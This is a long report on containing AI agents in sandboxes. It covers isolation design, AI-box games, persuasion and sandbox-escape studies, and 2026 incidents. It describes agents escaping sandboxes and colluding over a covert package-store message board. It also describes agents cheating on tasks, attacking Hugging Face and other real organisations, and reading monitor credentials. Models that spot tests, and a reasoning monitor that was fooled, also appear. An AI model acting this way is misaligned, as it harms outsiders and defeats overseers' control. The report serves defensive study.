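Such a check finds only the gaps that its author thought to test. While AISI's specialists were developing their escape tests, a model found and used a way out that they had not intended. A check at the start can also go out of date during a long task. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that the developer should reconsider whether the task should continue whenever an agent gains a new ability or tool.

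A control fails closed if its breakdown stops the activity it controls. If a traffic filter crashes, for example, all traffic should stop instead of passing unfiltered. The same principle applies to human oversight, so if an alarm goes off at night and nobody answers, the agent's run should end.

Failing closed is expensive because some alarms are false, and stopping a large training run leaves machines idle. In August 2026, OpenAI was still building software that would end an evaluation if on-call staff didn't respond. During an incident on 20 September, an automatic stop the company was relying on did not happen. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert. Developers therefore need to test the stopping mechanism as often as the sandbox's isolation,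 preferably by triggering it on purpose.

### A coding agent that installs packages

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that reads spreadsheets, and the repair requires a newer version of a software package. The agent works in a small virtual machine that the company creates for this job and destroys afterwards. The machine can't be completely sealed and needs seven openings for this job, because the agent has to receive the code, install the package and return the result.

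| Opening | Why the job needs it | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in, results out | The model acts through the sandbox | Results could attack or mislead the programs that read them | Limit their size and never run them as code |
| Project files | The agent has to read and change the program | Old passwords among the files, or planted instructions | Copy in this project only and remove secrets first |
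| Package store | The repair needs a new package | A route to the internet, messages from other runs, malicious packages | A read-only store of approved packages with no internet connection |
| Address lookup | Programs find the store by its name | Lookups that reach outside servers and carry data | Answer requests for the store's name only |
| Access to the code repository | The agent has to save its work | Changes to other projects | A program outside holds a short-lived token for this project |
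| Finished code | It is the purpose of the job | A build server may run it with wider access | Test it in a second sandbox and have a person review it |
| Activity log | Staff need to see what happened | The log server is one more program to attack | Allow new entries only, and pause the run if logging stops |

Real products have some of these features. In January 2026, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) examined the environment where ChatGPT runs code. It found that ordinary programs there had no outgoing internet access, but package installers could fetch what they needed through OpenAI's own selected sources. A separate tool could download files from certain public addresses. *Agent Sandboxing*, from OpenHands, a company that sells a coding agent, recommends a similar setup: an internal package source, a block on unauthorised traffic, and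 access to only the credentials and folders that the agent needs.

The package store deserves the most care. A convenient store fetches a missing package from the internet when an agent requests it, so a request from inside the sandbox causes traffic outside. In a safer design, a separate program downloads packages on its own schedule, checks them and places them in the store. The agent can read from the store but has no legitimate way to make it send requests to the internet. Installing a package often runs code that came with it, so the checks also protect the agent's work from malicious packages.

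This setup causes delays. If the separate program updates the store every night and the agent needs a package released this morning, the agent has to wait or hand the job back to a person. A company that can't tolerate these delays will probably allow exceptions, and each exception brings back some of the risk.

Even with all these measures, the repair itself could be wrong or deliberately harmful, which is the problem of wrong answers that Lampson set aside. The sandbox cannot detect a bad repair because it limits where the code can run, not what it will do for the company that accepts it.

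### Why layers must be independent

Engineers use several layers because any one of them may have a flaw. How much protection this adds depends on whether the layers can fail for the same reason. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each fails in 1 per cent of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million runs.

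Now suppose that in 0.1 per cent of runs, a single mistake disables all three layers. An administrator might load the wrong settings everywhere, for instance. The probability of joint failure becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001.

Although the shared cause is only a tenth as common as a fault in one layer, it would raise the number of times the layers fail together in a million runs from one to about 1,001.

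Adding a fourth layer would barely help if the same mistake disabled that one too. Joint failures from independent faults would fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million, but the thousand or so caused by the shared mistake would remain. Making the mistake half as common would prevent about 500 of them.

Two containers on one host share a kernel, so a single flaw in the kernel may defeat both. A firewall adds no protection if the software in the sandbox can change the firewall's settings. Layers can also share third-party code. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by several popular web programs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the flaw could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. If the programs inside a sandbox and the filter on its traffic both relied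 on Brotli, a single flaw in it might defeat both.

The calculation treats failures as accidents, but an agent trying to get out will look for them. After it gets past one layer, it can spend the rest of its time on the next, and a flaw it finds once may work in every later run. Real layers may therefore do worse than the percentages suggest. This is a reason to build each layer with different software and put different people in control of each, so that an agent has to start again at every layer.

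### OpenAI's new architecture

OpenAI set out a new architecture in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The plan in its technical report assumes that an attacker may take over any task, service or computer in the research system. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, behind two separate sets of network controls. OpenAI also plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes can still reach, and to test the boundaries continuously with its own models.

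Some details address shared causes of failure. Additional controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, and uses a service with stored web pages instead. OpenAI also planned decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes to check that the controls work.

The report lists these measures under the heading "Changes made", but much of the text describes work in progress. For example, outgoing access "is being restricted", and OpenAI "is developing" the testing tools. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut the number of permanent privileges, but a significant number of tasks involving Astra, its next leading model, still had to move to the new environments. By 26 August, OpenAI was describing some research as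 slowly resuming.

On 20 September, a wrong setting in the system that looks up internet addresses gave an OpenAI model limited access to the outside. According to Exame, OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days and added blocks in two independent layers, either of which would have prevented that access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the company also limited lookups to approved names and types of request.

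OpenAI's fuller account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for models in training. The models still have browsers and can practise searching and using applications, but they work with stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet.

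The research system is still not air-gapped, because OpenAI needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* mentions connections for performance measurements, logs and user identity checks. These ordinary services are of the same general kind as the package store and turned out to have similar weaknesses.

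OpenAI discovered this by having teams of its own agents attack isolated copies of the infrastructure. The agents had access to code and details of the settings, and processed hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They found flaws in almost every one of the remaining services that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines and communicated with agents they were not supposed to be able to reach. The flaws were at several levels of isolation, and OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of widely used programs, including the Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines.

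The agents' success shows that the containment still had real flaws after two months of strengthening, but not that an ordinary run would have escaped, because the agents had more help than a model in training would normally get. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's own summary that the agents had found no easy way onto the internet that the monitors would have missed. This doesn't rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would have noticed.

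By November OpenAI described more of the architecture as finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes with restricted privileges, virtual machines, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's own models continuously attack the system to test whether it holds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it has reserved substantial computing power for this work. The results now form part of its safety cases, the arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed securely.

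This is good evidence that OpenAI has built much of what it promised in August, but nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can inspect the repairs to open-source programs, but they learn little from this about how the company has configured its own network. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review also doesn't show whether the new training environment works.

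OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone. It now monitors most uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses that involve tools. In August it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It relies most heavily on sandboxing and monitoring together during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment.

### An old problem and scattered research

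Many computer security professionals saw little new in principle in the events of 2026. One reader of Schneier's post argued that the problem had always existed, because people believe sandboxes have properties they don't have. Others objected that engineers designed virtual machines to let several systems share a computer, not to contain an attacker. The standard advice, also old, is to give each program only the access it needs, keep and monitor logs, and assume that any useful software has flaws.

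If this view is right, developers already have many of the remedies and mainly failed to apply them. A security engineer could have recognised decades ago that connecting high-risk sandboxes to a shared service with internet access is a mistake. The flaws in coding agent products also look familiar. Rashidi recounts that the hacking contest Pwn2Own introduced a category for coding agents in 2026, and that contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded tricks that only changed what the model said, so an entry had to cross a security boundary through normal use of the product.

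The main change is that sandboxes now have to hold agents that can search for escape routes. The specialist at iximiuz Labs was surprised by how good agents have become at combining several small flaws into one escape, though not that attackers can do this. The security company Rapid7 concluded from its own experiments with models for security work that the more freedom a model has to pursue a goal, the more it needs containment and clear limits, because it may find approaches its testers never considered. A network that was safe enough for ordinary test programs may not contain one that spends days looking for a way out.

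Scale also makes the old remedies harder to apply. The anonymous OpenAI engineer said that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten replies telling the company to just disconnect its models. He explained that training needs many different tools and resources, and that people keep changing them. He still thought secure sandboxes were achievable.

Academic research helps developers with this less than its volume suggests. Rashidi collected 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of the systems in which agents run code and sorted them into 17 categories. Papers in different categories rarely cited each other, even when they dealt with the same problem. For example, some researchers study how often real lists of forbidden commands fail, while others design isolation. The two groups work separately, and none of the isolation papers tests its defence under the conditions in which the lists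 failed.

Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared test. One system in the survey adds less than 30 per cent to the running time of most requests, and another intercepted every high-risk command in its designers' own evaluation. The figures measure different things in different settings, so a developer can't use them to choose between the two. Only one of the 39 papers is mainly about controlling outgoing connections, although one such connection played a central part in OpenAI's July failure.

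The survey is a single-author preprint, and some of the fragmentation may come from how it sorts papers. It divides 39 papers into 17 categories, eight of which contain only one paper, and papers filed under other topics may still discuss egress. There is a more serious gap however the papers are sorted. According to Rashidi, every enforcement method in the survey assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest, and none addresses mistakes in writing them. In September, a wrong setting let an OpenAI model reach the internet.

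## Experiments on human guards and on contained models

A sandbox with no technical flaw still fails if the person in charge decides to open it. The first containment experiments tested whether someone in that role would do so. They took place long before any AI needed containing, so a human played the AI.

### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, set up the games in 2002 to settle an argument. People told him that a powerful AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with its makers, because they could always refuse to release it. He answered that an AI far smarter than humans would make them want to release it. He offered to play the AI himself in a private online chat of at least two hours. If the other player, the gatekeeper, still refused to release the AI at the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

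Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both announced afterwards that they had let him out. The only rules at that point were the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. He then wrote fuller rules for later players.

Some of his rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI's player can't offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. The release also has to be deliberate, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up and must decide alone. The AI's player also controls the facts of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can declare that the AI has supplied one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that the cure killed the patients.

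Requiring a deliberate release makes escape harder for the AI in the game than in real life. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a player recalls a game in which the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers approved microscopic robots that the AI had designed, and the robots then went into the atmosphere. The player points out that this would be an escape in reality, but under the rules the AI was still in its box.

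Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars, and by his own account won one and lost two. Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit and, according to Bloom and Multicore, won many but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and proposes changes to rules he found lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account.

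Three wins in five games is weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. The five gatekeepers were not a random sample, because they had approached Yudkowsky, and even with a random sample the true rate could lie anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. For a time he played only people who wanted to keep AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine an AI talking them round. People like that enjoy arguing about AI, which might make them easier to persuade than a bored security guard. They also lost almost nothing by giving in, since no real AI was released.

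Secrecy is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky wouldn't publish the conversations because he thought readers would tell themselves that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. He was probably right, but without the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether a real AI could use the same argument. A player might hint that a surprising result would make the public take AI risk more seriously. The rules forbid appeals to the real world, but only the two players know whether anyone made one. When a mailing list member asked what would happen if the AI's player lied, Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper had the final say on whether a game had followed the rules. This protects a gatekeeper who feels cheated, but readers still can't find out what persuaded a gatekeeper who was content with the result.

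Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they show that a person who has firmly decided to say no can still change their mind, because at least two such people did so after talking with another human.

A contributor to *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum, passed on a colleague's counterexample from real prisons, where many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way. Prisons have checks on their guards and penalties for disloyalty, so persuading one guard may not be enough to escape. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant others might try. His standard game has only one gatekeeper because it tests a narrower claim about one person in one conversation.

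### How well AI persuades people

Experiments no longer need a person to play the AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

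The human persuaders had a strong incentive, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
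| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations, but they still lost. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell the difference.

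The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### Strangers, donors and gatekeepers

A trained gatekeeper should be harder for an AI to persuade than these participants were. The gatekeeper knows that the speaker is an AI with a possible interest in getting out, and has instructions to refuse. Opening a box also has more serious consequences than changing an opinion about policy or giving away a few pence. A person whose opinion moves 13 points towards a position may still be unwilling to break a rule for it.

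Initial opposition is not much protection, though. Among participants who disagreed with the position at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points instead of 7.0 with people who knew more about the issue, so training a gatekeeper might help a little.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This decline is less reassuring for containment than for elections, because an AI has to persuade a gatekeeper only once. However, a rule that delays any release by a few weeks would give the gatekeeper time to reconsider.

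The experiments also lasted minutes and involved strangers. An AI that works beside the same person for months would have many more conversations in which to build trust, as Ava does with Caleb over several days in *Ex Machina*. Suppose a gatekeeper has a 1 per cent chance of giving in during any one conversation, and each conversation is independent of the others. After 300 conversations, the chance that the gatekeeper has given in at least once is

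1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If two people had to agree in the same conversation, and each decided independently, the figure would fall to about 3 per cent. Teammates are unlikely to decide fully independently, because an argument that convinces one may convince the other.

The clearest practical lesson is that limiting an AI to short, slow answers took away its advantage over the best human persuaders. A developer can impose these limits with little loss of usefulness on any system whose job is to answer a few questions, but they would be impractical for an agent that has to write thousands of lines of code. A slowed AI was also still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and Yudkowsky won his games while typing at human speed.

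### A sandbox inside a sandbox

A model that can find a flaw in its sandbox doesn't need to persuade anyone. Testing for this is awkward, because a successful test lets the model out. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, used the nested sandboxes of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which each container runs inside a virtual machine. They gave the container a deliberate weakness and put a secret line of text in a file in the virtual machine, so a model that can report the text must have left the container.

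The resulting test, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. The model has instructions to get out of the container it is running in, but they don't identify the weakness. Security experts had already documented every kind of weakness in the test. A specialist sorted the tasks into five levels, and two others checked the ratings.

| Level | Tasks | What an escape requires | Time for an expert | Success of the best early models |
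|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Noticing an obvious wrong setting | Under 10 minutes | High |
| 2 | 3 | A well-known method and a little searching | 10 to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | Specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40 per cent |
| 4 | 2 | Research into a complex flaw | 30 minutes to 1 hour | None |
| 5 | 3 | Deep understanding of the system | 1 to 2 hours | None |

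The best early models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each had five attempts at every task, or 25 attempts across the two hardest levels. A model with an 11 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 25 about one time in 18, so the zero scores at those levels didn't show that the models were incapable of these escapes.

Newer models soon managed them, though they could process 40 times as much text per attempt as the older ones. Within two months of publishing the first results, Marchand and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. It had five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, solved every task at least once, and succeeded in about 84 per cent of attempts overall. The overall rate is the stricter measure, because a model that succeeds in only 40 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving a task at least once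 in five. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work.

These figures measure how well a model can escape, when asked to, from an unmonitored sandbox with a known kind of hole. They don't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained sandbox. They are more worrying for careless set-ups, because improvised tests often have the weaknesses found at the lowest levels, and many of the early attempts cost only about a dollar each. The nested design is also limited because the agents had an internet connection, and a second wall around the container doesn't protect against what an agent does over that connection.

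A model that could escape may still score low on a test of that ability because it stops trying. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. It gave up early in 92 per cent of its failed attempts and refused some tasks outright. Marchand and colleagues suspected that a change in training had weakened its skills as an agent, but they couldn't establish the cause.

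Anthropic ran a less formal test on an early version of Mythos Preview. A researcher told the model to try to get out of its sandbox and send a message, and it did both. Without being asked, it then posted details of its escape on some obscure public web pages. The model was following an instruction when it escaped, so the escape is evidence only of ability. Posting the details is evidence of what it would do unprompted, but from a single case.

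### Agents that nobody told to escape

Developers need to know both how well a model can escape and how often it will try. Suppose a company runs agents a million times, and 1 per cent of the sandboxes have a flaw. If agents look for a way out in 2 per cent of runs and succeed half the time when a flaw exists, the expected number of escapes is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100.

Halving any of the last three numbers halves the result. The calculation assumes that these numbers are independent, but they may not be, since a model that is good at spotting flaws may also be more likely to try to exploit them.

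Some of the best evidence about what AI agents are inclined to do came by accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI gave agents with internet access two hacking challenges. AISI reports that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated.

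Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that figure doesn't describe any particular model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* puts the number of models at seven. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so five models took none. The agents were also working on hacking challenges, which makes attacking a stranger a smaller step than it would be for an agent repairing a spreadsheet program. Still, this evidence is better than a planned test in one respect, because the targets were real and nobody had arranged the situation to tempt the models.

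### Replaying an incident

Anthropic could study inclination more closely because it had complete records of several incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during a misconfigured test. Its researchers simulated that situation and ran newer models through it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

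The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Attacking simulated targets does no harm, but a model that too readily decides its targets are simulated can do a great deal of harm to real ones.

The researchers tried to distinguish between these possibilities for Mythos 5 by restarting it at chosen points in the original record and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements that everything was simulated therefore did not reliably predict how it would act when it had reason to doubt them.

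The same method showed that a single run can make a model look more cautious than it is. In another of the incidents, an internal research model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of that run, it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. This is the AI-box problem with software as the gatekeeper, because a monitor that relies on a model's explanation of its own actions gives the model a chance to persuade it.

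### Bait outside the sandbox

In November 2026 Anthropic published a much larger test of whether models are inclined to escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate flaws and left something useful outside, a trap that security specialists call a honeypot. The flaws were easy to find, so the results depend less on hacking skill than those of SandboxEscapeBench.

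Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The agent has to do ordinary system maintenance, and it cannot finish some tasks from inside the sandbox. The bait might be a password, an important file or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave. An agent that gets out lands in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

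O'Rahilly and Kaviani distinguish between an agent looking outside its sandbox and misusing what it finds there. They count an action as misuse only if no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. The distinction matters because an agent that opens the wrong folder while searching for a missing file has looked outside its sandbox, but few people would call it dangerous.

| Models | Misuse of the bait | Scenarios in which the model's reasoning suggested it was a test |
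|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 | 25.8 and 12.7 per cent | 29 to 36 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6 to 1.6 per cent | 43 to 67 per cent |

The four newer models looked outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in misuse to training that discourages crossing limits, but says this training can't fully account for Mythos 5.2's result. The scenarios were built to be tempting, and Anthropic warns against reading the rates as estimates of how often its models misbehave in ordinary use.

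The newer models were also more likely to suspect a test. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Sonnet 5.5 raised this possibility most often, in 67 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made the models more careful or whether training made them both more suspicious and more careful.

The published figures do put a rough limit on how much openly stated suspicion could explain. Suppose Sonnet 5.5 had the highest misuse rate among the newer models, 1.6 per cent, and that all of its misuse happened in the 33 per cent of scenarios where it voiced no suspicion. Its rate in those scenarios would be

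1.6 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 4.8 per cent,

which is still less than a fifth of the rate for Mythos 5. This assumes that the scenarios that aroused suspicion were otherwise similar to the rest. It also assumes that a suspicious model says so in its reasoning, which is the weaker assumption, because models don't always write down everything that affects what they do.

The models in Siren, like those in the incidents it replayed, ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. Anthropic calculated that the filters against hacking on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Tests without safeguards therefore overstate the danger for customers, but they are closer to the conditions in a developer's own laboratory, where staff often switch the filters off.

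Siren also tested some simple remedies. The most effective single remedy was to describe the sandbox to the model and give it six rules, such as not reading the host computer's files and stopping to report when a task needs access it doesn't have. This cut the number of times models reached outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent. Giving models a tool for reporting flaws reduced the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Some of the earlier crossings may therefore have happened because models were unsure where the boundary was, which careful instructions can fix.

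With the rules in place, the newer models reached outside in about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. The rules worked least well on the model that most needed containing. A developer testing a new model doesn't yet know whether it will follow such rules, so it can't relax the sandbox because of written instructions alone.

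## Case reports: the containment failures of 2026

In Anthropic's honeypot test, an agent that left its sandbox entered a second sandbox that contained nothing real. In several other tests and training runs in 2026, agents that left the sandbox were on the real internet, where they reached organisations that had not agreed to take part. These accidents are the best evidence of how boundaries fail in daily use and of how long a failure can last before anyone acts on it.

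### Hugging Face: what OpenAI saw, and when

The sandboxes in OpenAI's hacking tests had to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another while letting them fetch software from the internal package store. Agents got around both restrictions by exploiting flaws in the store. According to the dates OpenAI gave, people at the company saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

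| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet against the rules, and at about this time an internal team sees it | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the run continue | 22 |
| 4–6 July | The package store breaks down, and OpenAI repairs it | 15 to 13 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 12 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 11 |
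| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | 8 to 6 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 3 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the runs | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | 2 days after |

The team that noticed the forbidden internet access in late May also saw an agent using the store as a message board. The leaders who handled the breakdown in July did not know the board existed or why it mattered, so each group had only part of the explanation.

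The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Agents were scanning the research network, and investigating staff traced this to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also found that the agents were exchanging messages through the package store and using it to reach other systems. But the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The alert may have seemed harmless because an alarm about hacking is easy to explain away during a hacking test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched later.

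A week after the alert, the agents' heavy traffic disabled the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed the flaw it had found, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the store's developer. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board. But the tests then resumed with the same kind of agents and tasks. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

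Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems in less than 13 hours. They also used an outside company's customer account to store stolen data, and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

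OpenAI noticed none of this while it was happening. After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Willison also reports this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, which other agents were attacking by then. The next day, OpenAI told Hugging Face it had found some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

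Even on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had issued the alert. OpenAI told the public two days later, 56 days after the first forbidden internet access. For nearly all of that time, the company did not understand what it was seeing.

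### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the 198 tasks may only be very hard, but ExploitGym had warned that a fraction of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and the model rarely gave up. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to find the message board. Hard tasks also take longer, so it is difficult to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the extra time.

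*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of the agents' goals. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to get the answers to their tasks by cheating. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

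OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Even if the number was only 20,000, no more than 6 per cent used the board and no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. Most of the others may never have come across the board, so they didn't necessarily behave better.

A few agents did hold back. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, includes the reasoning of one agent that saw what another was doing, called it malicious and took no part. According to OpenAI, a second agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. One agent's refusal did little to contain the attack, because hundreds of others could continue without it. Reporting the attack to a person might have done much more.

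### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and announced on 30 July that it had found three, which took place in six runs. It had scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In each case, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

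In the first incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped when it identified them as real.

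Six runs in 141,000 is about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,500. This low rate doesn't show that Claude seldom attacks outsiders when it can, because the total includes every run that Anthropic thought might have had internet access. To judge the model, one would have to count only the runs with a working connection and a task that gave Claude some reason to use it. If there were 60 such runs, for example, Claude would have attacked someone in 10 per cent of them.

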